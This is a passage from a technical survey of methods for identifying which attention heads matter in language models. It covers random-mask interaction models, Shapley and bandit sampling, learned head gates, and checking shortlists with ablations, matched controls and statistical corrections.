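**f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)**

where the sum runs over all sets of heads T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of heads in T that are active. F(T) measures the importance of the combination T. For a set of one head, it is an individual effect. For two heads of which either suffices, F is −1/4 for each head and −1/4 for the pair. If the model needs both, F is still −1/4 for each head but +1/4 for the pair. The sign of the pair term distinguishes the two cases.

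With 96 heads there are 2⁹⁶ possible sets T, so measuring every F is impossible. Butler and colleagues found that when a combination of words in a model's input matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too, and they rely on the same pattern for heads. Decision trees pick up such patterns well because they build combinations one element at a time. The researchers measure performance under random masks, train a collection of small trees to predict it, and extract the F values from the trees. They then calculate which heads to keep from the largest of these values.

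Butler and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied three groups of three neighbouring layers separately, with 96 heads and 5,000 masks in each group. At every set size they tested, keeping the heads chosen this way gave higher accuracy on new questions than keeping those chosen by Lasso or the best of 5,000 random sets. The test had only 111 questions, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in the later layers than in the early ones.

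Each evaluation took about 1.7 seconds on one Nvidia H100, so 5,000 took about two and a half hours. Covering all 32 layers in groups of three layers would take about 55,000 evaluations, or 26 hours, but would miss interactions between heads in different groups. An induction head and the earlier head it relies on could easily be in different groups. At the same speed, ablating each head alone would take half an hour, and ablating every one of the model's 523,776 pairs of heads would take about ten days. Testing every pair is feasible in a model of this size because the multiple-choice questions are short.

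Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on maths. With 500 evaluations, ProxySPEX found five heads whose ablation lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. Their own method found heads whose ablation lowered it by 41.1 points with 300 evaluations and 34.1 points with 100. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of masks, but was helped by searching only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two most important maths heads. The comparison still suggests that modelling interactions adds little when one or two heads account for most of the effect.

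The trees can fail when a combination matters but its parts do not. Butler and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data, using sets of five elements that mattered only together. They showed that when a combination of words or image patches matters, its parts tend to matter too, but attention heads may not follow this pattern as closely.

### Shapley sampling and bandit methods

The Shapley value averages a head's contribution over every order of restoring the heads. This equals the average damage from ablating the head along with a random set of the other heads, when the share of other heads ablated varies evenly from 0 to 100%.

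A researcher can estimate Shapley values by ablating every head, restoring the heads one by one in random orders, and recording how much each adds. One order takes about as many evaluations as a single-head sweep and gives one sample for every head. A hundred orders for 1,024 heads would take about 102,400 evaluations. Most of these would test a model missing so many heads that it can hardly do anything. The credit may then go to whichever heads restore basic language, and the researcher would learn little about a particular skill in the intact model.

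Butler and colleagues give a formula for calculating Shapley values from the F terms, so the same random masks can provide both. But Shapley values give only one number per head, which is not enough to predict the effect of ablating a given group. They cite earlier experiments on input words in which SHAP's predictions were worse than always guessing the average, while Lasso's were much better.

Bandit methods reduce the number of samples by concentrating on the heads that could still rank highest. In a simple version, the researcher takes ten samples for each head, discards the lower half of the ranking, takes ten more for each remaining head, and repeats until one head is left. For 1,024 heads, this takes 20,460 samples, with 100 each for the last two heads. Giving every head 100 samples would take 102,400. If each sample is a separate comparison of the model with and without the head,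 this procedure still takes about 40,000 evaluations, so for Shapley values it makes more sense to use it on a shortlist of heads.

The same idea could make an ordinary sweep faster. If each sample is the result on one problem with one head ablated, the procedure takes 20,460 problem runs, compared with 102,400 for a full sweep with 100 problems and 20,000 for 200 masks. A head whose removal lowers accuracy from 78.5% to 50% would rarely fall into the lower half in the first round. This version does not assume sparsity or additivity, but it cannot detect backup heads.

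### When too many heads share the work

Lasso returns a short list of heads whether or not the behaviour depends on only a few. Suppose 200 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B each contribute 0.3 points of accuracy, for a total of 60 points. A mask that ablates 20 random heads will typically include two to six of these and lower accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points. With 100 problems per mask, the standard error of each measurement is about 4 points, so the differences between masks would be mostly noise. The regression might still give a few heads nonzero coefficients, but they would be different heads in the next run.

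In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how one copy of a model can pass its stored keys and values to another. They used 200 masks on Qwen3-4B, each covering about 5% of its 1,152 query heads. Four query heads share each set of keys and values in this model, so the researchers added the four heads' coefficients to rank the 288 sets. They kept only the highest-ranked sets and replaced the rest with zeros.

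When the receiving copy could also read the question, the ranking helped in some tests but not in others. Keeping the 50 top-ranked sets gave 87.6% accuracy on maths word problems, compared with 60.5% for 50 random sets. With 10 sets kept, accuracy was 88.3% for the top-ranked sets and 88.4% for random ones. A receiver that can read the question may need very little from the sender, so this near-tie does not show that the top 10 were the right ones.

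When the receiver had to rely on the stored keys and values alone, its accuracy stayed low with 150 of the 288 sets and recovered only with most of them. On word problems it reached 83.4% with 250 sets and 88.0% with all of them. No short list could have been enough for this task. Chen and colleagues note that many of the lower coefficients were zero or close to it, so the order of those sets depended partly on how they broke ties. They also caution that a sparse fit does not show that the ranking is reliable or how many heads matter. Their masks zeroed the outputs of query heads, while the later test removed keys and values, so a head's coefficient may not measure the importance of the keys and values it reads.

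*SPEX* (2025), which describes the predecessor of ProxySPEX, acknowledges that its method can also fail when there is no sparse structure to find. A researcher can test for this problem by predicting accuracy on new masks, as Kim and colleagues did, and by repeating the procedure and checking whether it finds the same heads. If the predictions fail, using more problems per mask will reduce the noise, and using more masks will reduce the dependence on sparsity. With 200 small contributors among 1,024 heads, k log(N/k) is about 330 before any constant or allowance for noise, so the advantage over a single-head sweep largely disappears.

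## Learning a gate for every head

Instead of testing random masks, a researcher can use gradients to search for a good one. The researcher multiplies each head's output by a number called a gate, which is 1 when the head works normally and 0 when it contributes nothing. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the gates. The objective has two parts:

**total loss = task loss with the gates applied + λ × number of open gates**

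The task loss preserves performance, and the penalty, weighted by λ, pushes gates to close. If λ is 0.01, closing a gate lowers the total loss only if it raises the task loss by less than 0.01 nats. The gates train together, so whether a head is worth keeping depends on which others are still open.

### Making on/off gates trainable

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of open gates, because moving a gate from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves that number unchanged, so its gradient is zero. Penalising the size of each gate would provide a nonzero gradient, but it would also weaken the heads the model needs.

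Louizos, Welling and Kingma solved this problem in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) by making the gates random during training. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) restates their procedure for drawing a gate z:

1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)
3. s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ
4. z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

Each gate has its own α, which is adjusted in training, while β, γ and ζ are fixed. Because γ is slightly below 0 and ζ slightly above 1, step 3 stretches the range of s past 0 and 1, and step 4 cuts off the excess. Many draws therefore land on exactly 0 or exactly 1. For example, with γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1, β = 2/3 and log α = 0, a u of 0.1 gives an s̄ of −0.06, so the gate closes completely. If u is 0.5 the gate is half open, and if u is 0.9 it is fully open.

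This is the hard-concrete distribution. It gives a simple formula for the probability that a gate is open at all:

**P(z > 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))**

With the same settings, the probability is 83% when log α is 0 and 20% when log α is −3. It changes smoothly with α, so the sum of these probabilities can replace the count:

**total loss = average task loss over random gates + λ Σₕ P(zₕ > 0)**

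Some later studies use a "straight-through" gate instead. The model runs with every gate rounded to 0 or 1, but the backward pass uses the slope of the smooth function that produced the gate's value before rounding.

### Pruning translation models

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) applied hard-concrete gates to the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. On English-to-Russian news text, closing 38 gates lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points from a score of about 30. On film subtitles, closing 44 gates lowered it by 0.25 points.

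Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object, were pruned last. The last 17 heads still performed every function that Voita and colleagues had identified.

But they kept training the encoder's weights along with the gates, and some functions "drifted" to other heads. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words, for instance, began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how few heads the encoder needs after retraining than of which heads the original model relied on. They did freeze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it could not take over the work of the missing heads.

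### Causal Head Gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, froze all the weights and trained one gate per head in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their gates are ordinary numbers between 0 and 1, without random sampling. An open gate is ambiguous in this setup, because the head may be useful or may make no difference to the loss, in which case nothing moves its gate. To distinguish the two, they trained the gates twice with opposite pressures:

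**loss = −Σ log P(correct text, given gates G) − λ Σₕ log(Gₕ / (1 − Gₕ))**

A positive λ pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them closed. Nam and colleagues first trained the gates with λ = 0, then started both versions from those trained gates so that the two would differ only because of λ. They also limited the size of the second term so that the task loss would dominate.

| Role | Gate when pushed open (G⁺) | Gate when pushed closed (G⁻) | Score |
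|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helpful) | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering (harmful) | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10 scores 0.10 as helpful, 0.05 as harmful and 0.86 as irrelevant.

The dividing line depends on λ. Suppose opening a head's gate lowers the task loss at a constant rate b. When λ pushes gates closed, the gate settles where b × G(1 − G) equals |λ|. Since G(1 − G) is never more than 0.25, b must be at least 4|λ| for the gate to settle there. With λ at −0.1, a head with b = 1 keeps a gate of 0.89, while one with b = 0.3 closes completely even though it helps. The heads labeled "irrelevant" can therefore include many that make small contributions.

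Nam and colleagues used three tasks: mathematics problems with worked solutions, questions about syntax, and common-sense questions. On average, 53% of heads had a helpfulness score of at least 0.5 for mathematics, compared with 26% for syntax and 27% for common sense. For each of the last two tasks, more than 60% of heads were irrelevant.

To check the scores, they ablated heads from the highest score down and measured the log-probability of the correct text. The log-probability fell as they removed helpful heads, stayed about the same for irrelevant ones, and rose for harmful ones until none were left. This confirms that the scores predict the effects of ablation when the other gates are set to G⁺, but a head's effect in the intact model could be different.

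They also compared the gates with activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Heads that patching had identified on simple word tasks and abstract patterns had significantly higher helpfulness scores than other heads. They used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 runs, so a head needed to be useful in only one run.

### Masks for larger models and for connections

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put hard-concrete gates on the connections between components. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta, has 3,872,820 of these. When a gate closes, the value passing along the connection changes to its value from a contrasting prompt:

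**input along the connection = z × (clean value) + (1 − z) × (contrasting value)**

They trained two sets of gates to reproduce the full model's predictions on logical expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They trained one set on prompts with an instruction and the other on prompts with three solved examples.

| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
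|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Circuit trained on instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Circuit trained on examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Shared by both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that prompts with instructions and prompts with examples rely largely on the same mechanism. Nam and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a version of their method that trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one kind of prompt and destroy it on the other. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was making nouns plural, gates meant to remove instruction-following cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% and left accuracy with examples at 92%. Gates meant to remove the use of examples worked less well, because accuracy with instructions, which they should have preserved,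 fell to 21%.

These findings would be compatible even if they came from the same model and task. If two kinds of prompt share every head except one that only the first kind needs, closing that head is still enough to break the first kind. The overlap between separately trained circuits is better evidence of how much the two kinds share.

Two studies from 2026 reverse the usual goal and look for heads whose *removal* improves the answer. Both concern contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour something merely because it appears in the prompt. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, training stops as soon as the model no longer prefers the statement from its context, and a penalty discourages switching off more heads than necessary. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* ranks heads by their trained gates and removes the top 80, a number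 chosen on separate prompts by weighing recovery on misleading prompts against harm to ordinary ones.

### Training steps, memory and a sweep

A training step takes roughly as much compute per text as three forward passes, however many gates there are, so the total compute depends on how many steps and texts the training needs.

An example in the PyPI documentation for *Causal Head Gating (CHG)* uses 500 updates before adding the pressure and 500 after. If each of the two directions takes 500, the total is 1,500 updates. Assuming 8 texts per update, one fit takes as much compute as 36,000 forward passes. Ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on 100 texts takes 102,400 forward passes. Fitting the gates therefore takes about a third of the compute, but ten fits from different random starts would take three and a half times as much as the ablation sweep. The advantage of gates grows with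 the number of heads, provided that larger models don't need more updates.

Nam and colleagues report that fitting the gates takes minutes. The gates need almost no memory, and the frozen weights need no gradients. But the backward pass still needs intermediate results from nearly the whole model, because the first layer has gates too.

Gates on connections need far more memory because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so those outputs must be stored separately. Each CodeLlama-13B run took 6,000 steps and about 35 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, or 1,120 processor-hours. Testing every connection individually on 200 prompts of 64 tokens would take about 3,600 hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

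Bhaskar and colleagues also timed three methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Each method removed 96.6% of the connections. ACDC, one of the three, is a greedy search that tests connections by patching them one at a time. The table gives the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. Random guessing between the two names would give about 0.69.

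| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Learned gates | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The time needed to learn the gates barely changes with dataset size, because training always ran for 3,000 steps of 32 prompts. On a small dataset, attribution patching is about 130 times faster, but the circuit it finds is much less accurate.

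### Different starts keep different heads

Nam and colleagues repeated each fit from 10 random starts. The table gives the percentage of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored at least 0.5.

| Task | Helpful in all 10 runs | Helpful in at least one | Harmful in all 10 runs | Harmful in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
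| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

For syntax, the second and fourth columns add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads counted as both helpful and harmful, almost always in different runs. A single run is therefore not enough to label an individual head reliably. Still, the runs overlap more than they would by chance. If each had picked a quarter of the heads as helpful at random, about 94% would have been helpful in at least one run and practically none in all 10.

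Other masks have been more stable. Bhaskar and colleagues trained gates for GPT-2 small from 12 random starts on each of three tasks. Any two circuits typically had a Jaccard index of 0.5 to 0.7, so circuits of equal size shared 67% to 82% of their connections. All 12 reproduced the model's predictions about equally well. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) independently trained two masks of 32 heads, labelled "gate-on" and "gate-off", in each of three models. The two masks shared 18 heads in Qwen3-4B, 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18 in Gemma-3-12B. Two random sets of 32 would share about one head in the first two models.

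Agreement between random starts does not prove that a circuit is unique, because similar training runs may keep reaching the same solution. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternatives by penalizing the reuse of connections from an earlier circuit. In GPT-2, they found two circuits for the Mary and John task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both reached 100% accuracy with everything else set to zero, yet they shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance. The researchers also found a circuit of just three connections, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

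### Sufficient sets and necessary heads

If either of two heads can do the same job, the penalty closes one gate and leaves the other open. The remaining head is sufficient but not necessary, and a run from a different random start might keep the other one. A head whose gate stays open in every run is more likely to be necessary, but only ablating it with all the other heads active can show whether the full model depends on it.

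Chen and colleagues argue that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, without any ablation to activate a backup. But when they removed the first circuit and left every other connection active, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit works when almost everything else is off, but it does not make up for the loss of the first. Training explicitly rewarded this drop in accuracy, and other active connections may interfere. A circuit's success in isolation does not show that it does the same job in the full model.

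Partly open gates can also give misleading results. A gate of 0.5 halves a head's output, and later layers may never have received that kind of vector at that strength. Rounding the gates to 0 or 1 can also change the result. If ten similar heads each have a gate of 0.4, together they contribute as much as four full heads, but rounding at 0.5 removes them all. Hard-concrete gates reduce this problem because most end up near 0 or 1, as Voita and colleagues found. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits after rounding, using cutoffs that were usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

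Even a circuit with on/off gates may score well without doing the task. When the task is to predict the year a war ended, one common score is the total probability of years after the war's start minus that of years before it. A circuit that always answers "99" would do well on this score without comparing any years. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a score that uses only the ten years on either side of the starting year. They also trained on one set of prompts and tested on another, since gates can overfit a small sample.

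They warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. To check for this, they removed each connection in four GPT-2 circuits twice, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Connections that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit. Removing some others had a small effect in the circuit and none in the full model, possibly because the circuit lacked the backups that normally make up for their removal.

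## Testing a shortlist of heads with ablations and controls

Every fast method of ranking heads makes mistakes, so researchers who cannot ablate every head often work in two stages. They first rank all the heads with a fast method, then test the few at the top by actually ablating them. Kramár and colleagues call the second stage verification.

Suppose a researcher has a shortlist of 20 heads. Ablating each one alone takes 20 evaluations of the model, and ablating all 20 together takes one more. Comparing the group with 100 random groups of the same size takes another 100. These 121 evaluations are about 12% of a single-head sweep in a model with 1,024 heads, and about 1.4% of one in GLM-4.5, which has 8,832.

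Ablating the shortlisted heads together is worth the extra run, because single ablations can understate their combined effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests four shortlisted heads in the first layer of a model with 84.3% accuracy on the target task. Zeroing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, a total of 36.6. At least one of the heads would have looked irrelevant from these results alone. Zeroing all four together lowered accuracy by 69.2 points, about as much as zeroing all 16 heads in the layer.

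Zeroing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 84.7%. Removing them raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.096 nats, nearly as much as the 0.117 from removing the shortlist. They are a good comparison because they affect the model's general performance about as much as the shortlist does, yet only the shortlist matters to the task.

### Held-out prompts and many tests

A head can reach the top of a ranking by luck. Suppose 1,024 heads have no effect, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 1 percentage point. The five largest measured effects will still average nearly 3 points. If the researcher measures the same five heads on new prompts, their average effect should be close to zero. Researchers therefore choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, called the held-out set.

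At the 5% level, a significance test gives a false positive for about one irrelevant head in 20, so testing 1,024 irrelevant heads produces about 51 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00005 for 1,024 heads and 0.0025 for a shortlist of 20. The threshold for the shortlist is valid only if the heads are tested on prompts that were not used to select them. Otherwise, the correction must divide by 1,024.

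The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to 5% at most. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank) / (number of tests), and accepts every head up to that point. With 20 tests, the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.025. If the tests are independent, this procedure keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted heads to 5% at most.

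A few unusual prompts can also distort a ranking. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) masked every head in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B one at a time. Masking a head sometimes raised the loss hugely on a handful of problems, so they split their 384 to 768 problems into three or five subsets and took the median effect across subsets. If the subsets give 0.02, 0.03 and 1.00 nats, the mean is 0.35 but the median is 0.03. They report that rankings became more stable in development runs, but give no figures. The median hides any head that is vital for only a few problems, and a held-out set is still needed because every subset contributes to the ranking.

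### Choosing control heads

Removing 20 heads is likely to do some damage whichever heads they are. To allow for this, a researcher ablates B random sets of the same size and counts the number, k, that do at least as much damage as the shortlist:

**p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)**

The number of random sets limits how small p can be. The minimum is 0.17 with five sets, 0.048 with 20 and 0.001 with 1,000.

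Random sets of heads drawn from the whole model may be a poor control for the shortlist. Some heads in the first layers are necessary for almost every task, so ablating a shortlist of early heads could do more damage than ablating random sets, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. A layer-matched control ablates a different head from the same layer for each head on the shortlist.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared language models with people. They patched heads in Gemma-4-12B to find those sensitive to changes in a problem's content, such as a painting instead of a mountain, and those sensitive to changes in the relation, such as north instead of south. Compared with zeroing random heads, zeroing the content-sensitive heads reduced the match between the model's answers and people's more, and zeroing the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less.

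They conclude that content-sensitive heads make the model's answers resemble people's. But these heads tend to be in earlier layers than the relation-sensitive ones, and the random heads came from the whole model, so depth could explain part of the difference. They also used only five random sets of each size, although they combined the results across many sizes. Layer-matched controls would make the conclusion much more secure.

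Random sets can vary widely. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares shortlists of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, with 20 layer-matched random sets each. No shortlist beat all 20 of its random sets at steering the model's answer. The random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so the result of comparing a shortlist with only one or two of them would have depended heavily on which sets were drawn. The researchers repeated two of the comparisons with 250 sets, which lowers the minimum p-value to 0.004, about the level a Bonferroni correction requires for a dozen shortlists.

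They also used controls matched for both layer and attention to the image. Ablating the shortlisted heads that were necessary for the task still did more damage than ablating these controls, so high attention to the image alone does not explain why those heads matter.

The way a graph shows the controls can make a shortlist look more exceptional than it is. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) plots random sets as a band of one standard error around their mean, using three sets for one measure and 16 for another. With 16 sets, the standard error is a quarter of the standard deviation, so a shortlist can fall well outside the band even if several random sets did more damage.

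A control can also show that a model is simply fragile. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns heads to roles such as retrieving facts, then compares ablating 8 to 64 heads from each role with ablating heads that have no role. In Qwen3, ablating the heads with roles did much more damage. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply whichever heads were ablated, so the fall is not evidence that the roles are correct.

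### Five heads in GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) combined these safeguards in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a repeated sequence of four common words, predicting w₄ after "w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄ . w₁ w₂ w₃". Huang used 100 examples to select five of the 144 heads and another 100 to test them.

The first problem was that an existing program Huang was checking ablated heads at the wrong step. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, 64 from each head, and then multiplies it by a single matrix that contains every head's O. Removing one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The program zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, when each number already contained contributions from all 12 heads. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and its top five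 heads included none of the correct top five. An error like this is easy to miss because the program runs normally and produces a plausible ranking. Huang's corrected code includes a test that the ablation changes only the intended head's numbers.

Accuracy was also a poor measure of the effects. The model already completed 99.5% of the sequences correctly. If an ablation lowers the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the word usually remains the model's top choice, so accuracy does not change even though the log-probability falls by 0.59 nats. Huang therefore ranked heads by log-probability.

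The table gives results in nats on held-out examples for GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads. The effects are averages over heads ablated one at a time.

| Measurement | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the top five heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect of five random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect of five layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Top five: effect on copying minus effect on arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |

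The top five heads in GPT-2 small matter for the task. None of 1,000 random draws matched them, and the layer-matched comparison also gave p = 0.001. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974).

The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weak. Huang also measured their effect on addition problems, and the figures in the table imply that ablating them did an average of 0.273 nats of damage, two thirds of the damage to copying. Compared with random heads, the difference of 0.139 nats gave p = 0.078. In a single larger rerun, planned in advance with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although the effect on copying remained. In DistilGPT2, the difference was significant (p = 0.001).

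Addition is not an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 small got every problem wrong. An ablation can still lower log-probability, but it cannot damage an ability the model lacks. A task the model does well would test specificity better.

Huang does not claim that the five heads perform induction, and their positions in the model support that caution. Three are in the first layer, so they cannot use information from an earlier head, which an ordinary induction head needs. They may prepare information for induction heads or do something more general. Huang also used only zero ablation and never ablated the five heads together.

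The 1,000 control draws required no extra runs of the model. Huang had already ablated every head, so each draw averaged five existing results, and the whole experiment took 199 seconds on a laptop processor. In a model too large for a full sweep, a researcher has to ablate the control heads as well. Ablating 100 of them individually would provide enough results for many draws, but ablating heads together in groups requires a new evaluation for each group.

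### A stress test of what heads do

Researchers often go further and claim that a head has a particular role, such as selecting addition. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this kind of claim in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions for comparison. Each head received a selectivity score:

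**selectivity = damage to the target family − greatest damage to any other family**

Damage is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer when a head's output is set to zero. For each of the 18 combinations of model and prompt family, Quirke took the five most selective heads. As a group, these heads were cleanly selective in 13 combinations, caused wider damage in two and were not selective in three.

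Quirke checked these lists with 256 random masks that each zeroed 32 heads and 1,024 that each zeroed 8. The masks recovered the main arithmetic head in Qwen and the top digit head in Llama, but did not recover every group of five. Quirke then ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of each top five. In Qwen, one head accounted for 0.259 of the 0.364 nats of damage to arithmetic. For digits in Llama, the five individual effects add up to 0.631 nats, but ablating all five together caused only 0.545 nats of damage, so their effects overlap. Testing every subset is practical only for very short lists, since 20 heads have more than a million subsets.

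Whether a head seemed to matter only for arithmetic also depended on the measure. When Quirke checked the answers Qwen wrote, ablating the main arithmetic head lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on 120 arithmetic prompts and by as much as 10 points on other prompts, mainly clock times.

The next test used a simple classifier, or probe, that averages a head's outputs for each kind of prompt and assigns a new output to the nearest average. Probes using the combined outputs of five top-ranked heads identified the prompt family 76% to 93% of the time, but random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Being able to identify the task from a head's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the head has a special role in the task.

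Quirke also tested when each head's output is needed, by ablating the head throughout and then restoring its normal output only while the model read the prompt or only while it produced the answer. For Qwen's main arithmetic head, restoring the output during the answer repaired all the damage, while restoring it during the prompt repaired 2%. For the main clock-time head, restoring it during the prompt repaired 82% and restoring it during the answer repaired 6%.

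If a head selects addition, copying its output into a prompt for another operation should make the model more likely to add. Quirke copied heads' outputs from prompts for one operation into matched prompts for another. The table shows how much this raised the log-probability of the first operation's answer.

| Model and prompts | Head | Damage repaired in the prompt | Change in the original operation's answer (nats) |
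|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | layer 8, head 1 | 95% | +0.126 |

The clock-time head's output carries general information about the prompt it came from, not specifically a choice of addition or subtraction. Copying it into another prompt seemed to transfer the operation, but in Quirke's control, where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding score still rose by 1.338. Mistral's comparison head failed a similar control, and the other four heads had almost no effect or the wrong effect.

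These failures don't prove that no head selects an operation. Quirke ran the full test in only about 8 of 15 combinations, with 25 prompts per family. To check the method, Quirke added a known function vector, an internal encoding of a task, to prompts that left the task open, and success rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly requested the opposite task. The head experiments also had to overcome an explicit request, so they may miss some real transfers. The study does show that a head can be necessary, readable and able to repair its own ablation without carrying an operation into a new prompt.

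### Heads that the shortlist left out

Testing a shortlist exposes false positives but not missed heads, such as the sycophancy head that Jain and colleagues found only by ablating every head in its layer. A researcher can look for missed heads without a full sweep by ablating a random sample of the heads not on the list.

Suppose a researcher ablates 59 heads chosen at random from those not on the shortlist, and none has an effect. If 5% of the unlisted heads mattered, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unlisted heads matter. Among 1,000 unlisted heads, almost 50 could still matter, more than twice as many as on a shortlist of 20.

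Lowering the upper limit to 1%, or 10 heads in 1,000, takes a sample of roughly 260 to 300 heads. Ruling out even a single missed head with 95% confidence takes 950 of the 1,000. If one of the original 59 heads does matter, the upper limit rises to about 8%.

Saying that a head has "no effect" also requires a threshold. If each measured effect has an error of several percentage points, the sample can rule out only large effects. The remaining heads could still include many with small effects, or pairs in which each head compensates when the other is ablated.

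Kramár and colleagues developed a check that limits the *size* of any missed effect instead of the number of missed heads. After AtP\* has ranked the components, the researcher sets aside the top ones and patches random subsets of the rest, with each component having a 1% or 3% chance of being in a subset. For every component, the researcher compares the average effect of subsets that include it, m₊, with the average of those that don't, m₋. To test whether its true effect could be as large as some threshold θ, the researcher calculates

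**t = (θ − |m₊ − m₋|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)**

Here s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of subsets in them. A large t means that an effect as large as θ is unlikely. For example, if the averages differ by 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the 95% upper limit is about 0.036. The limit for the whole set is the smallest θ that the test can rule out for every component. Because every component has to pass, testing many of them does not add false findings, as it would in a search for important heads.

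Kramár and colleagues applied the check to all components of Pythia-12B outside the top 1,024. In one case, the limit fell fairly early to the size of the largest effect that AtP\* had missed. In another, where AtP\* had missed nothing large, the limit kept falling as they patched more subsets.

Each run of the check tests many components, and the researcher can draw a different prompt pair each time. The check therefore saves the most runs when there are many prompts or when every token position counts as a separate component. On a single prompt pair, patching 1,000 whole heads one at a time takes only 1,000 runs, so the check may not save any.

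It also relies on the effects of patched components being roughly additive. If two heads back each other up and each has a 1% chance of being in a subset, only one subset in 10,000 will contain both, so the limit can be low even though losing both would destroy the behaviour.

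## Which heads drive in-context learning: the correlational claim tested

Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence for those models was only correlational. Later researchers ablated induction heads in models of up to 20 billion parameters. They also had a rival explanation to test, because others had found heads that carry information about the task shown in a prompt's examples.

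### How researchers find function-vector heads

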